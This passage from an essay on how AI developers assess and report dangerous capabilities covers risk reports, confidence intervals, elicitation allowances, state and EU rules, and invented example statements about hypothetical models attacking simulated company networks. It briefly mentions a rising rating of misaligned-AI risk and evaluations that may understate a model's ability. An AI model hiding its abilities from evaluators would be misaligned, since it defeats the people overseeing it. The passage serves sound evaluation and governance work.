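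Anthropic criticized its own approach on similar grounds in February 2026. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for industry-wide action. In biology, the quick tests no longer settled the question either way, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results.

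Developers could restore much of the meaning of a "not ruled out" verdict by adding a probability. Suppose a developer estimates an 8% chance that one model has crossed the risk threshold, 20% for the next model and 45% for a third. With a cutoff of 4.8%, all three models get safeguards and the same "not ruled out" verdict, but a government could see from the probabilities that the danger was growing.

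Stating a criterion for removing the safeguards would also help, because otherwise a temporary precaution can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it wrote that it might remove the new protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold, but it didn't specify what result would lead it to that conclusion.

A developer that applies safeguards because of an uncertain danger has already judged that the probability is high enough to justify them, and it could at least publish a range, as EFSA's experts do. Developers may hesitate because the estimate would depend heavily on judgment, and a precise figure might suggest more knowledge than they have. If a company published a 20% chance that its product could help terrorists, that number would also appear in headlines and perhaps in court. This prospect probably deters developers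 more than any technical difficulty.

### From thresholds to overall risk

Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by changing what it reports. Since February 2026, its policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the overall risk. A yes-or-no answer about capability is now only one part of the assessment.

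This is closer to what outsiders need to know, because a dangerous ability behind strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker ability with none. But any error in the capability estimate carries over into the estimate of remaining risk. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and its safeguards have a 10% chance of failing against a serious attacker, the chance of both is 2%, provided the two are independent. If the first figure should have been 60%, the risk is three times as high. A broader report therefore still needs the intervals and allowances behind the capability verdict.

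Risk Reports can also repeat the earlier vagueness in different words. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic calls the remaining catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible". Both 0.1% and 5% might count as "low", but the difference between them matters a great deal when the stakes are this high.

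In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the new policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. But after reading the August report, Mowshowitz admitted being wrong to doubt the value of Risk Reports, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of information that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Both judgments can be right, because the reports give outsiders more evidence but the policy gives them less assurance about what Anthropic will do in response.

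### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

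Neither state requires a confidence interval, a safety margin or an allowance for poor elicitation. A developer could probably satisfy both laws with a short summary saying that it ran certain tests and treats the model as High.

The European Union goes further in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in advance, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable after including a safety margin.

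The margin has to reflect uncertainty about the source of the risk, such as whether the model's ability will improve after the assessment. It also has to reflect uncertainty about the assessment itself, for which the code's examples are incomplete elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, and about the safeguards, which attackers may get around. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes this requirement as a duty to quantify the margin, although the code doesn't prescribe its size.

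The code also requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities in a way that minimizes the risk of underestimating them, and to match the effort that people likely to misuse the model could realistically make. In their report to the EU's AI Office, developers have to explain why the risk is acceptable, describe the margin, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These are close to the falsification conditions that Reed and colleagues looked for in system cards and didn't find.

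The public may see little of these reports. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have to publish only high-level summaries, and only when that is needed to reduce risks. Complying with the code also doesn't guarantee safety. METR (2025) offers developers a free template framework based mainly on the code, but warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

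### From a score of 0.60 to a verdict

The invented evaluation can supply the material for a full statement. Suppose its 24 tasks are simulated company networks, and the capability threshold is the ability to break into more than half of mid-sized companies' real networks without human help. The indicator threshold is an average success rate of 0.70. (The average is the right measure if a failed attack alerts the defenders.) Model A succeeds in 60% of its attempts, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is

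$$0.60+1.645\times0.084\approx0.74.$$

This is above 0.70, so the capability is not ruled out.

An interval based only on run-to-run variance would have reversed the verdict on Model A, because its upper bound would be about 0.65, which is below the threshold. OpenAI calculated intervals for ChatGPT Agent by resampling attempts at the same problems, and warned that they could be too narrow because they leave out some of the variation between problems.

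If the developer built more networks, for a total of 100, and the model still averaged 0.60, the correct bound would fall to 0.67. The developer could then rule the capability out if sampling error and run-to-run variance were the only problems. But suppose it has also retested four older models with tools improved over a year, and their scores rose by 4, 7, 9 and 10 points. Adding the largest gain as an allowance for elicitation raises the bound to 0.77. Even with thousands of networks, the score plus the allowance would be 0.70, so the developer could never clear this model just by adding networks. It would have to show that its elicitation had missed less of the model's ability. With 100 networks, an allowance of 0.03 or less would be enough.

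The developer also needs to estimate the probability that Model A's full success rate is above 0.70. For this it should use the typical gain from better tools, about 7.5 points, because using the largest gain is deliberately cautious. That puts the best estimate of the full rate at 0.675. Allowing for the spread of the four gains, the probability is about 39% with 24 networks and would be about 31% with 100.

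A rate above 0.70 on simulated networks doesn't prove that the model can break into real ones. Suppose five outside experts, on average, give a 50% chance that a model above 0.70 has the real ability and a 2% chance that a model below it does. The probability that Model A has the ability is then

$$0.39\times0.50+0.61\times0.02\approx21\%.$$

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, is useful for writing the statement. It recommends that evaluators explain what question a test addresses, which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have a conflict of interest. SecureBio also commits to disclosing how insufficient access is likely to have affected its judgment of the risk. The developer's statement could read as follows.

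> This statement covers whether Model A can break into the networks of more than half of mid-sized companies without human help, a capability for which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. The company published its decision rule on March 1, before testing began. Under that rule, the company rules the capability out if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the model's success rate, plus an allowance for ability the test missed, is below 0.70. It rules the capability in only with evidence from real networks. If it can do neither, it applies the safeguards when the probability of the capability is above 4.8%, because it considers missing the capability 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Company staff had a version of Model A without refusals attack 24 simulated networks five times each, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It succeeded in 72 of 120 attempts, or 0.60, and no attempt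 crashed. The 95% interval for its success rate on similar networks is 0.44 to 0.76, and the one-sided upper bound is 0.74. Better tools later raised the scores of four older models by 4, 7, 9 and 10 points, so the company adds the largest gain to the upper bound, bringing it to 0.84. The simulated networks had no security staff, so real ones are probably harder to attack. The same six engineers built all 24, so the networks may be unusually alike and the interval too narrow. The company estimates a 21% probability that Model A has the capability. Five outside experts judged how well the test predicts success on real networks, and depending on which expert is right, the probability could be from 9% to 32%. The verdict is "not ruled out", and the company is applying the safeguards. It will remove them if Model A averages 0.53 or less on 100 new networks. It will rule the capability in if Model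 A breaks into at least nine of ten real networks whose owners have agreed to the test.

Readers who reject the company's cost ratio can use their own. At a probability of 21%, the safeguards are justified if a miss costs more than about four times as much as a false alarm. Even at the lowest estimate of 9%, a ratio of about ten is enough. At 21%, there is a 79% chance that a perfect further test would show the safeguards to be unnecessary, so such a test is worth at most 0.79 times the cost of a false alarm.

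The removal condition is also easy to check. With 100 networks and similar variation, a score of 0.53 gives an upper bound of just under 0.60, and the allowance brings it to just under 0.70. A score of 0.54 would not meet the condition, so if the company later cleared the model at 0.57, everyone could see that it had changed its rule.

### When the crossing is clear

A developer that rules a capability in has to worry instead about memorized answers, accidental hints and unrealistically easy tasks, any of which could overturn the verdict. Hidden ability would only strengthen the verdict, so the developer no longer needs to make an allowance for it. The test results also need a stronger link to real harm. Under the experts' judgments above, even a perfect score on the simulated networks would put the probability at only about 50%, which is ample reason to apply safeguards but doesn't establish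 the capability. The statement for a second model, under the same policy and rule, therefore relies mainly on a test against real companies.

> Model B broke into 22 of the 24 simulated networks on all five attempts and never broke into the other two, for an average of 0.92. Counting each network as a single result gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.76, which is above the indicator threshold of 0.70. Because the simulated networks had no security staff, the company paid an outside security firm to run Model B against the live networks of ten mid-sized companies while their defenders were at work. The firm's fee did not depend on the result. Model B broke into nine of the ten, which gives a lower bound of 61% for the share of similar companies it could break into. The capability threshold is 50%. The firm read the records of all ten attacks and found no leaked passwords and no help from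 its own staff. The nine successful attacks used seven different flaws. All ten companies volunteered, and their defenses may be weaker than average. The company and its outside experts put the probability that Model B has the capability at 95% or higher. The verdict is "ruled in", and the safeguards apply from today. The company will review the verdict if it learns that the volunteers had unusually weak defenses. It will also repeat the test in a year on ten companies drawn at random from those willing to take part, because defenders may have improved by then.

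The company would leave the names of the ten businesses and the seven flaws out of the public version. ISED suggests giving such details to those who can fix the problem, which here means the businesses and the makers of the flawed software.
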